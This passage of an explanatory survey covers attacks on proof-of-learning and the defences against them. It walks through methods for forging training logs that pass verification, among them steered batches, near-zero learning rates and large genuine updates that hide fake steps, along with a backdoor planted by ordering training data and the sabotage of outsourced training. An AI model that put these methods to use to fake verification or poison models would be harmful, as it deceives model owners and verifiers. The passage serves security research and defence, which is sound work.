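Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding an exact match among valid images is computationally infeasible. The toy example was easy because its neuron had whole-number weights, which let whole-number changes cancel out. Real weights rarely allow that. Finding small whole-number solutions to linear equations can be very hard, and some cryptographic hash functions rely on that difficulty, but Suliman and colleagues don't prove that forging is equally hard. *Data Forging Is Harder than You Think*, an earlier version of the work, reports that simple gradient-based searches for forged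 data also leave large errors.

In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) allow replacements from anywhere in the input space. For a single example, they bound the volume of replacements whose gradient matches the original to within ε by a multiple of ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the dimension of the data and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data barely changes the gradient. If d − r is 20, a tolerance 100 times smaller reduces this bound by a factor of 10^20. They extend the result to batches and conclude that random sampling will almost never find a forgery. They also argue that a forger would need unusual data, which statistical tests could detect.

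Something with a small volume can still be easy to find. A line has no area, but anyone with its equation can find a point on it, and Suliman and colleagues find their invented batches in much the same way. Some replacements also look typical. Thudi and colleagues show that if the gradient changes smoothly with the data, a slightly altered copy of an example gives almost the same step. Such a copy could pass a statistical test, but it would hardly convince anyone that the company had not used the original.

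### What unforgeable steps would give a verifier

The results on data forging differ mainly in which replacements they allow and how close the match must be:

| Work | Replacements allowed | Match required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thudi and colleagues | Other examples from the dataset | Approximate | Errors of about 10^(−6) with large batches |
| Kong and colleagues | Other examples from the dataset | Similar model, same membership inference results | Possible for most examples, but not for outliers |
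| Baluta and colleagues | Other examples from the dataset | Exact | Impossible at every tested checkpoint |
| Suliman and colleagues, experiments | Other examples from the dataset | Within hardware noise | Existing attacks usually fail |
| Suliman and colleagues, theory | Any real numbers | Exact | Infinitely many solutions for large enough batches in narrow networks |
| Suliman and colleagues, conjecture | Valid images and labels | Exact | Thought to be infeasible, but unproven |
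| Dixit and colleagues | Any point in the input space | Approximate | Possible, but only in a tiny part of the space |

Unforgeable steps are most useful to a verifier who can demand an exact match and knows the full training set. If a step is unforgeable, only one batch from that set leads from its first checkpoint to the next. To deny having used an example, a company that keeps the same checkpoints has to replace the example in every batch where it appears, so one unforgeable step among those is enough to expose the company. A court could use this in a copyright dispute. In practice, the verifier would need the same hardware and software as the prover. If the prover can invent data, the verifier also has to know the original training set, for example because the prover published hashes of it before training.

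Training steps that can't be forged do much less to settle who owns a model. Baluta notes that they don't rule out a different training run, with other checkpoints, that ends in the same weights. A thief who has only the final weights needs a run like that, and has no genuine log in which to swap data. Thudi and colleagues therefore say their method is not an attack on proof-of-learning.

Known results on the hardness of recovering data from gradients concern gradients that some real batch produced. They don't rule out a thief making up checkpoints and then finding data to connect them, because the thief can choose checkpoints that make the data easy to find.

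## Reaching known final weights by a cheaper valid path

A thief could also start from fresh random weights and train forwards, steering towards the stolen weights W_T. Every step would be a real gradient step, so the log would pass even if the verifier checked all of it, and the thief would never have to undo a step. Proof-of-learning withstands this attack only if knowing the stolen weights doesn't reduce the computation needed to reach them.

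### Defining a cheap forgery

That requirement is the cheapness assumption, and Fang and colleagues define the kind of algorithm that would break it. Let E be the expected computation needed to produce an honest log that ends in W_T. An algorithm that takes the dataset D and the weights W_T and returns a valid log ending in W_T is "c-cheap" if its expected computation is less than c·E, for some c below 1. For example, a 0.5-cheap algorithm forges logs with less than half the expected computation of honest training. The cheapness assumption holds exactly when no c-cheap algorithm exists.

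The definition assigns an amount of computation to each log, but doesn't count the computation used to find that log. Taken literally, the assumption would fail whenever honest logs require different amounts of computation, because an algorithm could search for as long as it needed and return the log that requires the least. The assumption makes sense only if the computation used in the search is also counted.

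The definition also covers only logs that use the owner's dataset, so it excludes a forger who invents training data. But a verifier who has never seen the original data may not notice that the forger's data is invented. Fang and colleagues tested both cases.

### What a cheap algorithm would have to do

They also prove two lemmas about c-cheap algorithms, though neither establishes whether such an algorithm exists. Both use Chebyshev's inequality, by which a quantity with standard deviation s lies at least r from its average with probability at most s²/r².

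According to the stability lemma, a c-cheap algorithm mostly produces logs that honest training would rarely produce. The argument has three steps:

1. With probability at least 2/3, the cost of a forged log is within a of the forger's average, where a is √3 times the standard deviation of the forger's cost.
2. The forger's average is below c·E, so such a log costs less than c·E + a.
3. An honest log that cheap would be at least (1 − c)·E − a below the honest average. The probability of this is at most Var(C) / ((1 − c)·E − a)², where Var(C) is the variance of the honest cost.

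The paper prints +a in the denominator of the bound, but the proof gives −a and holds only if a is less than (1 − c)·E. Suppose honest training takes 100 units of work on average, both standard deviations are 5, and c is 0.5. Then a is about 8.7, and the correct bound is about 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the printed formula. The sign matters more when the forger's work varies widely. As a grows, the printed bound gets stronger, while the correct one gets weaker and eventually provides no limit.

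Fang and colleagues suggest that a verifier might use this property to detect forgeries. But the rare logs in the lemma are the ones that take little computation to produce, and a verifier can recognise those only if it can tell from the log how much computation was needed. It can do this when a log is unusually short, but not when a forger has used a shortcut to find a log of normal length.

The second lemma concerns a forger who relies on luck, training honestly again and again until one log happens to be cheap. The chance that a single run costs at most c·E is no more than

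P = Var(C) / ((1 − c)² · E²)

With c = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5% of the average compute, P is 0.05² / 0.5², or 1%. The forger then needs about 110 honest runs to have a two-thirds chance of getting a log that took at most half the average compute. This estimate is optimistic for the forger because Chebyshev's inequality allows for any distribution of compute. If compute followed a bell curve, half the average would be ten standard deviations below it, which happens about once in 10^23 runs. If every run had the same number of steps and took the same compute, repeating runs would never produce a log that took less.

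The lemma also assumes that every one of these runs ends in W_T, but a fresh run would not end there. It rules out forging a proof by luck but doesn't cover a forger who uses W_T to guide the run.

### Models that are easy to steer

If a model's loss is convex and has a single lowest point, every run that trains to convergence ends there, whatever its starting weights and batch order. Fang and colleagues point out that an adversary would then reach the owner's exact weights. The adversary still has to train, but can do so with less computation by choosing the data.

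In *Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied a teacher who knows the target weights of a linear model and supplies one example for each training step. The gradient is a multiple of the input, so the teacher can invent an input parallel to the line from the current weights to the target, which makes the step move the weights along that line.

Suppose the weights are (0, 0), the target is (3, 4), the learning rate is 0.1 and the loss is half the squared error. The teacher invents the input x = (3, 4) with the label y = 10. The model predicts 0, so the gradient is −10·(3, 4), or (−30, −40). A single step then moves the weights exactly to (3, 4), replacing the whole training run.

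Limits on the size of the inputs or the choice of labels can prevent reaching the final weights in a single step, but for common losses such as squared and logistic loss, each invented example can still reduce the remaining distance by at least a fixed factor. If each one halves the distance, ten examples reduce it about a thousandfold. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis*, got the same exponential speed by drawing inputs at random and inventing only the labels.

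A forger who can invent data can therefore reach a linear model's final weights with less computation than the original training took. A deep network is harder to steer toward chosen weights because it has far more weights than an input has numbers, and each input changes many weights at once, so the forger can't choose each change separately.

### How far apart honest runs end

To see whether deep networks ever return to the same weights, Fang and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the final weights of independently trained models, much as Jia and colleagues had done for their reference distance:

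| Model | Average distance between runs | Average length of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 71.5 | 55.5 |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | 58.1 | 44.6 |

The length of a weight vector is its distance from zero, so two ResNet-20s were further from each other than either was from a network with all its weights set to zero. The angle between their weight vectors is about 80 degrees, not far from the 90 degrees expected between two random directions in so many dimensions.

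Part of the distance may come from how the neurons are numbered. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A thief who trained to a renumbered copy of W_T could reverse the renumbering in every checkpoint and still have a valid log. The distances in the table compare weights directly, so they don't measure how close a run comes to the nearest renumbered copy. Still, there are so many possible sets of weights that a thief has no realistic chance of hitting any copy by accident.

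### Choosing the order of real data

An attacker can steer a network's behaviour by choosing which real examples it trains on. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, taught an image classifier to respond to a trigger, a pattern that makes it give an answer the attacker has chosen. They computed the gradient that images with the trigger would produce, sampled 300 batches of ordinary images, and trained on the batch whose gradient came closest. With one trigger and batches of 32, the classifier gave the attacker's answer for 91% of test images, compared with nearly 100% when the attacker put the trigger into the training images.

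Many different sets of weights would respond to the trigger, but a forger has to reach one particular set. Shumailov and colleagues say that finding a precise batch match is intractable.

Fang and colleagues tested whether real examples could lead a model to W_T. For each training example in the dataset, they took an adversary's model, applied one gradient step on that example alone, and checked whether the model had moved closer to W_T. No example brought either ResNet-20 or ResNet-50 closer, whether the model started with random weights or had been trained for 200 epochs to reproduce the stolen model's labels.

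A batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so they infer that reordering the data is unlikely to work. But a batch can move the model closer to the target even when each of its examples alone would move it farther away. Suppose the target is one unit east of the model. One example moves the model 0.2 east and 1 north, and another moves it 0.2 east and 1 south. Either step alone leaves the model about 1.28 units from the target, but a batch of both examples moves it 0.2 east, leaving it 0.8 away.

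Repeating the test with a very small learning rate would settle this. The sideways movement would then add almost nothing to the distance, so an example that pointed even slightly towards W_T would bring the model closer. If every example still moved the model away, every batch would too. But this result would cover only the next step, and a path can reach W_T without getting closer at every step.

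The experiment also lacks a comparison with the owner's run, which did reach W_T. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) offers a way to make one. It uses saved checkpoints to estimate how far each example moved a language model towards the final weights of its own run, accounting for the other examples processed alongside it. If genuine examples also seemed to lead away from W_T when tested one at a time, Fang and colleagues' result would mean much less.

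One method steadily reduced the distance to W_T, but it required the forger to alter the optimiser, so a verifier who accepts only standard optimisers would reject the log. The forger trains normally for a few steps, then combines the recorded updates in whatever proportions land closest to W_T. This resembles an existing technique that speeds up training by extrapolating from recent steps. Fang and colleagues made ten such jumps per epoch with ResNet-20. After 200 epochs, which took as much computation as honest training, the distance was still well above zero. Combining a few updates can remove only the part of the remaining difference that lies in the directions of those updates.

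### Inventing the data

Fang and colleagues then looked for a synthetic dataset on which ordinary training would end in W_T. They alternated between adjusting the data to reduce the model's distance from W_T and training the model on the adjusted data. The forger can't add this distance to the training loss, because the log would then include W_T, which would reveal the forgery.

On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the training loss and the distance often moved in opposite directions. Fang and colleagues therefore think the attack is unlikely to get close enough, but they don't claim to have ruled it out. They rescaled both curves to run from 0 to 1, so the curves don't show how close the model came. A rising loss doesn't make a log invalid, although it could expose the forgery to a verifier who tests the model's performance along the way.

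In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) had more success reproducing a target model's behaviour. They searched for extra training data that would make chosen weights a resting point, where the average gradient is zero. Any amount of added data can be enough for linear regression with squared error, but for logistic regression it may have to exceed a certain share of the original data.

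They also tried this on deep networks, using deliberately damaged models as targets. Directly overwriting the weights of a ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.7 percentage points. Retraining from scratch with about 1.3 invented examples for every real one reduced it by 20.0 points. They judged success by accuracy, so the retrained weights may have been far from the target. Optimising the data also took 1,000 epochs, so the method is unlikely to take less computation than a 200-epoch training run.

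### Hitting the target with one batch

Zhang and colleagues proposed putting all the steering into the last step. In their Attack I, the forger:

1. Trains honestly from a random start, for far fewer steps than the owner.
2. Takes one batch of real images and adds adjustable noise to the pixels.
3. Computes where a gradient step on this batch would lead.
4. Adjusts the noise to bring that point closer to W_T, while keeping the noise small.
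5. Repeats the last two operations until the step lands within the threshold δ of W_T.

The forger has to work out how the gradient changes with each pixel, which requires second derivatives. Fang and colleagues timed the code for a related attack and estimated that each round of adjustment takes 43 forward passes, about as much computation as 14 training steps. If the forger trained for 7,800 steps instead of 78,000, the computation saved would be enough for about 4,900 rounds, so the attack would take little computation if it worked.

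Neither team got Attack I to work. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a starting point for better attacks and warn that the optimisation may never converge. Their paper reports results for the attack, although Fang and colleagues write that Zhang's team didn't evaluate it. On CIFAR-10, the forgery took about as long as honest training, and its normalised l2 reproduction error was 0.28, compared with 0.033 for an honest log. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 0.66 for the forgery and 0.33 for the honest log.

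The forgery did better than the honest log on one measure, the largest error in any single weight (0.15 against 0.51 on CIFAR-100). A verifier who used only that measure could not accept honest logs without also accepting the forgery.

### Does a batch have enough numbers?

Fang and colleagues explain the failure of Attack I by comparing dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values, while an update to ResNet-20 has about 270,000 numbers. Pixels are also limited to whole numbers from 0 to 255, whereas weights vary continuously. Images can therefore produce only a tiny subset of all possible updates.

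This is convincing for a single image, but the attack adjusts a whole batch. A batch of 128 images has 393,216 pixel values, more than the number of weights, so there are more unknowns than equations. This helps the forger, although it also stops an attacker from identifying a batch of more than 87 images.

Restricting pixel values to whole numbers doesn't settle the matter either. At eight bits per pixel value, the batch holds about 3.1 million bits, or nearly 12 for each weight. If the possible updates covered the space evenly, that would be enough to set each weight to about one part in 3,000 of its range. A threshold of a hundredth of the reference distance requires less precision. A single image, by contrast, provides less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

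ResNet-50 has roughly 24 million weights, so by this count one batch has too few pixel values to steer them. But a forger can spread the steering over many steps, and about 60 batches together have as many pixel values as the network has weights.

Counting alone therefore doesn't explain why the attack failed. The possible updates are unlikely to cover the space evenly, since every update is an average of single-example gradients from the same network. If no valid image pushes the weights in the direction of W_T, no batch will. Zhang and colleagues blame the search method, arguing that gradient-based training is suited to minimising a loss, not to adjusting it until it gives a chosen update. Their experiments don't show whether no suitable batch existed or the search failed to find one.

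### Tools from dataset distillation

Dataset distillation deals with a similar problem. It tries to replace a large training set with a small synthetic one that trains a model almost as well. *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (2022) introduced a method that optimises the synthetic data so that a few training steps on it lead to the same weights as many steps on real data.

*Prioritize Alignment in Dataset Distillation* (2024) sets out the procedure. Researchers first train a model on the real data and record its weights. They pick a recorded point W_t and a later one W_(t+M), train from W_t for N steps on the synthetic data, and adjust the data to reduce

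‖Ŵ_(t+N) − W_(t+M)‖ / ‖W_(t+M) − W_t‖

Ŵ_(t+N) denotes the weights produced by training on the synthetic data. A value of 0 means they match the target exactly, and a value of 1 means they are as far from it as the starting point was.

If N is much smaller than M, this is close to what a forger wants. But both points come from the same recorded run, and a forger who stole the model has only the final weights from the owner's run. Making new recordings would cancel out the saved computation. *TGDD* (2025) reports that the original method stores 200 recordings. The method also doesn't aim for an exact match, and *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes later methods designed to reduce the remaining mismatch between the two paths.

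*Multimodal Dataset Distillation via Phased Teacher Models* (2026) analyses what happens when a straight line from the first weights to the last replaces the recorded path. A forger could draw such a line from any random start to W_T, but wouldn't know whether training on real data could lead from that start to W_T. The paper's line joins the two ends of a real run, so real data is known to lead from one to the other.

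Researchers can now also optimise data through longer stretches of training. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) computes "metagradients", which measure how the result of training would change if each example counted for slightly more or less. It works on segments of the run to make this practical for modern models. A forger could use metagradients to adjust the data so that training ends closer to W_T. But computing a metagradient for a stretch of training requires running that stretch, so the forger would save computation only if the forged path were much shorter than the owner's.

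The forger's task may be easier when the owner has fine-tuned a public model (trained it further on new data), because the forger then knows both the starting and final weights. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses both to search a large collection of text for examples whose gradients at the starting weights point towards the final ones. It selects existing text because the method can't generate text that directly matches the training path, as is possible with images. *WARP* (2026) also starts from both sets of weights, and blends them to fill in the missing checkpoints.

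The goal of both projects is to learn about the owner's data, which is easier than reaching the exact final weights. Even so, both start with information that Fang and colleagues' forger lacked. Experiments that start from unrelated random weights provide little evidence of how well proof-of-learning would protect a fine-tuned model.

### Failed attacks and open problems

Fang and colleagues believe that no c-cheap algorithm currently exists for deep networks, but they accept that no set of experiments can cover every attack. The few methods they tried on two image classifiers failed, but all but one of the researchers had helped to invent the scheme, so these failures are much weaker evidence than years of failed attacks on SHA-256. Poorly tuned attacks would have failed in much the same way even if the problem were not hard.

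Fang and colleagues also say that proving a forged path takes less computation than honest training "reduces to open problems in learning theory". In cryptography, a reduction is usually reassuring because it shows that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a problem that experts have long failed to solve. This reduction offers no such reassurance, because a proof of security would first require settling whether knowing a minimum of the loss makes it easier to find a training path to it. That question is open because nobody understands the training of deep networks well enough, and the answer could favour the forger.

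They compare the forger's task to knowledge transfer, in which one network learns from another. Existing transfer methods mostly preserve a model's behaviour on its task, whereas a c-cheap algorithm would have to reproduce every weight. They expect any successful attack would probably come from advances in learning theory that lead to new optimisers.

A thief may not need to reach the exact final weights, W_T. The 2021 security requirement also covers valid logs for an altered copy that performs about as well, a kind of forgery that Fang and colleagues leave aside. The thief could train a new model on the stolen model's answers and log the run honestly. This would violate the requirement if it took less computation than the owner used.

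## Passing verification without inverting a gradient

A thief who can't find a valid path with little compute can still try to pass verification with an invalid log. In the 2021 scheme, the verifier reruns the k steps from one logged checkpoint and checks only that the result is within the threshold δ of the next. It doesn't check how the prover obtained either checkpoint.

Suppose two logged checkpoints are a distance *a* apart, and the rerun moves the weights a distance *b* from the first. The result is at most *a* + *b* from the second checkpoint, even if the rerun went in the wrong direction. If *a* + *b* is below δ, that stretch of the log passes. A log can therefore pass even if no training produced it, as long as its checkpoints are close together and its steps barely move the weights.

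### Checkpoints closer together than the threshold

Zhang and colleagues were the first to exploit this. In their Attack II, the forger places checkpoints at even intervals between a random start and the stolen weights W_T. To shorten the distance, the forger draws random values and arranges them in the same order of size as the final weights, which the initialisation test allows because it ignores which weight has which value. For example, if the final weights are (0.9, −0.4, 0.1), the random values (−0.2, 0.3, 0.05) are about 1.31 away. Rearranged as (0.3, −0.2, 0.05), they are only 0.63 away and pass the test just as well.

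The attack keeps the steps small by adding slight noise to real images and adjusting it until the gradient is almost zero. Such a gradient is easier to produce than the particular one Attack I needed, because a model's gradient is near zero on any example it already fits well. The search therefore resembles ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, adjusting the noise cut the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared length of the gradient from 61 to 0.12, without visibly changing the images.

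Attack III adjusts all k batches in a stretch together, using the gradients at the start of the stretch. This works because the weights hardly move before the end. The extra error is at most

η² · α · β · (k − 1)(k − 2) / 2

Here α and β are upper limits on the size of the gradient and on how fast it changes with the weights. With the averages Zhang and colleagues measured (0.03 and 0.025), a learning rate of 0.1 and k = 100, the formula gives about 0.04. For ResNet-20, a threshold of a hundredth of the reference distance would be 0.71.

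They set k to 100 and counted a forgery as successful if its reproduction errors were smaller than those of an honest log and it took less time to make. The number of steps in the forged log had to fall within a certain range:

| Model and data | Steps in the honest log | Attack II | Attack III |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
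| ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

In a shorter log the checkpoints are too far apart, and a longer one takes more time than honest training.

The attacks also worked when the owner and the forger used separate halves of CIFAR-10, so a verifier could not expose the forger by finding altered copies of the owner's images. The attacks still took less time than honest training when the forger had the slowest of four graphics processors and the owner had the fastest. The forger could perturb the intermediate checkpoints so that their accuracy rose roughly as it does in honest training, which would pass a check that only looks for improving performance.

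### Where Attack II saves computation

A forged step in Attack II takes 31 gradient computations by Zhang and colleagues' count, one for the step itself and three for each of ten rounds of adjustment, while an honest step takes one. The attack therefore saves computation only by logging fewer steps. A forged log takes less computation than 78,000 honest steps only if it has fewer than about 2,516 steps, and one with 1,000 steps takes about 40% as much.

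Fang and colleagues give a much higher estimate of at least (43n + 1)·k forward passes per checkpoint interval, where n is the number of rounds, compared with 3k for honest training. With ten rounds, one forged step would take as much computation as 144 honest ones. The log could then have no more than about 540 steps, too few for the attack to work on CIFAR-10. But in the original timings, a 4,000-step forgery took about as long as 78,000 honest steps, or about 20 honest steps per forged step. The rounds must have been fewer or faster than in this estimate.

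A verifier could require a minimum number of steps. Zhang and colleagues answer that forged logs can be about as long as honest ones. That is true of Attack III on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the longest worthwhile forgery had 8% as many steps as the honest log.

### The dispute over the interval and the threshold

Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several of the inventors, objected in the blog post *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* that the attack let the forger choose k, which should be the verifier's decision. When they reduced k from 100 to 10, the attack failed on CIFAR-100. A shorter interval allows a smaller δ. Attack II then struggles because, as they explained in a later paper, small constants that the software adds for numerical stability keep the gradient above zero even when a model's prediction matches the label perfectly.

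Setting k = 100 did not especially favor the forger, though. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2021 paper had suggested one checkpoint per epoch, which would make k 390.

Fang and colleagues also argue that the verifier has no reason to reveal δ, yet they assume in their threat model that the adversary knows both δ and Q. Secrecy would add little protection, because a forger can shrink the errors by adding more checkpoints.

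The bloggers also objected in their post that the errors in honest logs were about ten times smaller in the attack paper than in the 2021 experiments. They suspected that the attackers had created and verified their logs on the same machine. Using one machine would hardly have helped the forgery, because its errors come mainly from the gaps between checkpoints. Noisier honest logs would have forced the verifier to accept larger errors, making the forger's task easier.

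The post concluded that publishing hashes of the training data instead of the data itself would easily address the weaknesses, but the group's next attack needed no training data.

### Updates that are almost zero

In the 2021 scheme, the prover reports the learning rate. In Fang and colleagues' infinitesimal-update attack, the forger reports a rate so close to zero that no data could move the weights far. The checkpoints again lie along a line from a random start to W_T. The forger computes no gradients and can put random data in the log.

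This attack would work even if gradients were impossible to invert, so the 2021 scheme would be insecure even if the strongest form of the one-way function hypothesis were true. If every training step used the output of a perfect one-way function in place of the gradient, multiplying that output by a number close to zero would still barely change the weights, and the forged log would still pass verification.

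Fang and colleagues tested the attack five times each on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50. The verifier checked every stretch against a threshold of 0.008 times the reference distance, and the forged errors stayed far below it throughout. On CIFAR-100, they were less than a tenth of the errors from Attack II.

The table gives the computation per checkpoint interval in forward passes, by their estimates, with ten rounds of adjustment for Attacks II and III:

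| Log | Forward passes per interval | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 3k | 30 | 300 |
| Attack II | At least (43n + 1)·k | 4,310 | 43,100 |
| Attack III | At least 43n + 1 | 431 | 431 |
| Infinitesimal updates | About 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures understate the saving from infinitesimal updates because they are based on a forward pass that takes one arithmetic operation per weight, about the same as calculating a point on the line. A forward pass on a batch of 128 examples takes at least 256 operations per weight.

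A fixed δ low enough to reject the forgery would also reject honest logs. With k = 10, a log of 78,000 steps has 7,800 stretches. If the line from the start to W_T is as long as the reference distance, each gap is 1/7,800 of that distance, or about 0.00013. The largest errors in honest logs were about 0.001 even for single steps.

The attack also affects the assumption that valid logs take substantial computation to produce. Fang and colleagues describe infinitesimal-update logs as invalid, but they formally define a log as valid if all its updates pass the thresholds. By that definition, these logs are valid and take almost no computation, so the assumption is false for any fixed threshold loose enough to accept them.

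After a successful forgery, a court has two logs that pass verification for one model. Suliman and colleagues observe that the logs may then imply that the owner both did and did not train the model on the same examples.

### Large updates that hide the rest

The other weakness is the rule of checking the Q largest updates in each epoch. It relies on representativeness, the assumption that the selected updates include an invalid one whenever the log does. Fang and colleagues carried out an attack that the inventors had foreseen and named it the blindfold top-Q attack.

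In each epoch of the forged log, Q segments come from genuine training at a very high learning rate. The remaining checkpoints lie on a line back towards the path to W_T, and the gaps between them are smaller than any of the genuine updates. With Q = 5, the verifier checked the five largest updates in each epoch, which were all genuine, and accepted them, but it would have detected the forgery if it had checked a sixth.

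The forger has to perform exactly the steps that the verifier will rerun. These make up about 13% of honest training with k = 10 and about half with the default settings in the published code. The paper's formula gives an average of 3kQ/S + 1 forward passes per interval, where S is the number of steps per epoch. This is correct only for k = 1, because an epoch has S/k intervals, not S. The average should be 3k²Q/S + 1, which is about 4.8 instead of 1.4 when k = 10.

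Random checks would probably catch this attack. With k = 10, 34 of the 39 stretches in an epoch are false, so a single random check has an 87% chance of hitting one. But if those stretches also had near-zero learning rates and gaps below δ, they would pass, and checking more of them wouldn't help.

### The smallest adequate threshold

A verifier who reruns steps also relies on reproducibility, the assumption that repeating any honest step with the same data and settings gives an error no larger than some bound δ. The 2021 scheme used one fixed bound, as if the noise followed the same distribution at every step. Zhang and colleagues saw larger honest errors early in training than later, and suggested lowering the bound as training progresses. They also noted that a forger could respond by placing the later checkpoints closer together.

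Fang and colleagues proved that each step has a best threshold, meaning the smallest one that still accepts a required share of honest updates, such as 99%. As a ball around the average honest update grows from radius zero, the share of honest updates inside it rises continuously from 0 to 1, so there is a smallest radius at which the share reaches 99%. This holds for all the usual distance measures if the noise varies continuously. For example, if the noise in a single weight followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001, that radius would be about 0.0026.

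The proof doesn't provide a way to find the radius for a real network. That would require knowing the noise distribution at each checkpoint, which depends on the prover's hardware and software. A verifier could estimate the distribution by rerunning every step many times, but this would take more computation than the original training and would measure the noise of the verifier's own machines. The verifier also doesn't know the average honest update, so it has to compare the logged update with a rerun that is also noisy.

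A companion result shows that if forged updates follow a known distribution, there is a largest threshold that accepts no more than a chosen share of them. If this threshold is below the smallest one that honest provers need, no threshold can both accept honest provers and keep false acceptances within the chosen share. The assumption of a known distribution is doubtful because a forger can choose updates to suit the test.

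Thresholds that vary with the training settings look more promising. Most of the noise in a step comes from small errors in the gradient, which the step multiplies by the learning rate. With a learning rate near zero, the noise in honest training should be near zero too, and so should the best threshold. A stretch of infinitesimal updates would then fail verification unless its checkpoints were almost identical.

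### A threshold proportional to the update

Fang and colleagues propose replacing the fixed threshold with

δ = α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

The logged update g is the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints, g′ is the update the verifier gets by rerunning the stretch of training between them, and α is a constant, unrelated to the α in Attack III. Suppose the weights change by 0.009 in a forged log but by only 0.00001 in the rerun. The error is about 0.009, which a fixed threshold of 0.71 would accept. With α = 1, the proportional threshold is 0.00001, so the stretch fails.

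The new threshold also limits the angle between the two updates. Drawn from the same point, g and g′ form two sides of a triangle, and the error g − g′ is the third. With α = 1, the stretch passes only if the third side is the shortest. The angle between the updates is opposite that side, so it is the smallest of the three and, because they add up to 180 degrees, must be less than 60. For smaller α, the largest possible angle is 2·arcsin(α/2), or about 6 degrees for α = 0.1.

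In tests with α = 1, the verifier rejected both the infinitesimal-update attack and Attack II. Honest training with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual still passed in all five runs. Fang and colleagues say the method stops all current and past attacks, but the tests they report don't include the largest-update attack. A proportional threshold alone cannot stop that attack, because every update the verifier selects is genuine.

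They also did not prove that the threshold is optimal or that a forger can't get around it. With α = 1, the logged and recomputed updates may differ by almost the length of the shorter one. A forger who computed genuine gradients could use this allowance to push every checkpoint towards W_T. Training paths are usually indirect, so many small pushes in the same direction might cover the distance in fewer steps than the owner took. Nobody has published a test of this.

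A test of *SciCheck*, which also judges errors relative to movement, accidentally showed how much a loose relative threshold can miss. Nguyen and colleagues had a simulated forger stop training after 35 steps of a 50-step stretch. The error was 0.58 of the distance that a full rerun covered, which was within the verifier's tolerance of 0.65, so the stretch passed. If errors stayed at that level, a hired worker could skip the last 15 steps of every stretch and save 30% of the computation, and checking more stretches would not help. The same experiments suggest that the limit could be stricter, at least for small models, because the largest error in the verifier's own reruns was only about 0.08, a tenth of the loosest tolerance.

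### Attacks and defences since 2024

In outsourced training, a worker may do nearly all the work but alter it slightly to sabotage the model. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tested whether proof-of-learning's distance check would catch this. The attacker tried to change a model's answers on 100 chosen examples by adding a small amount of a second gradient, one that favoured the wrong answers, to each honest gradient. The amount was as large as the verifier's threshold allowed, and the threshold was the largest distance seen in honest reruns. The table gives the share of the chosen answers that changed:

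| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 400 | k = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classifier) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (language model) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A larger k raises the threshold and gives the attacker more room, which supports the inventors' view that the verifier should keep k small. But the attack on ResNet-152 changed most of the chosen answers even at k = 1, with a threshold no looser than honest training required. Measuring performance would not have exposed the sabotage. In a separate test, attacks on all ten targets succeeded while the image classifier's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

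Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of weights, and check the whole spread of differences instead of a single distance, so that a large change to a few weights stands out. The attack failed against this check on all three models at every value of k up to 2,000. However, the limits on these differences still come from measurements of honest runs and may not hold after a substantial change in the model or hardware. The method also does not cover attacks on the optimiser's internal state, and it relies on a committee of verifiers with an honest majority.

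Chang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the vulnerability of schemes based on rerunning steps "has not been fixed yet". They also broke a scheme that checks only statistics of the checkpoints. One of its tests relies on the maximum distance between successive checkpoints being smaller in honest training than in a forgery. With five epochs between checkpoints, however, that distance was 0.021 for the honest log and 0.019 for the forged one.

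Their own defence tests whether the logged path contains information about real data. The verifier creates a small set of synthetic images on which training roughly follows the path, trains new models on them, and measures the models' accuracy on real images. If several people claim the same model, the verifier favours the one whose log leads to the highest accuracy. With the largest synthetic sets they tried, the honest log led to higher accuracy than the best forgery in all six combinations of model and dataset, by a factor of between 1.07 and 1.41.

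The forger sometimes won with smaller synthetic sets. For a small network on CIFAR-10 with 100 synthetic images, the honest log's accuracy was 0.54 times that of the best forgery. The infinitesimal-update attack was among the easiest to detect, because its path doesn't depend on the training data. The hardest to detect was ordinary training with an added penalty for distance from W_T, where the forger hid the penalty inside an executable program. A method that ranks competing logs can't judge a log submitted on its own. The supporting theory assumes that finding data to produce a chosen update takes more computation than performing the update, so it still depends on an unproven claim about how hard gradients are to invert.

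*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proof-of-learning that can withstand adversaries as an unsolved problem and cites both sets of attacks. Some later designs try to remove the tolerance for error. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) attributes the attacks to that tolerance and reports that its mechanism prevents them. In its experiments, only provers who did part of the training honestly escaped detection, and checking an honest proof took 6.1% of the training time. Liu and Sharma likewise require sampled steps to replay exactly, which leaves no margin for hiding a false update.

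## Securing the proof with commitments, hashes and cryptographic proofs

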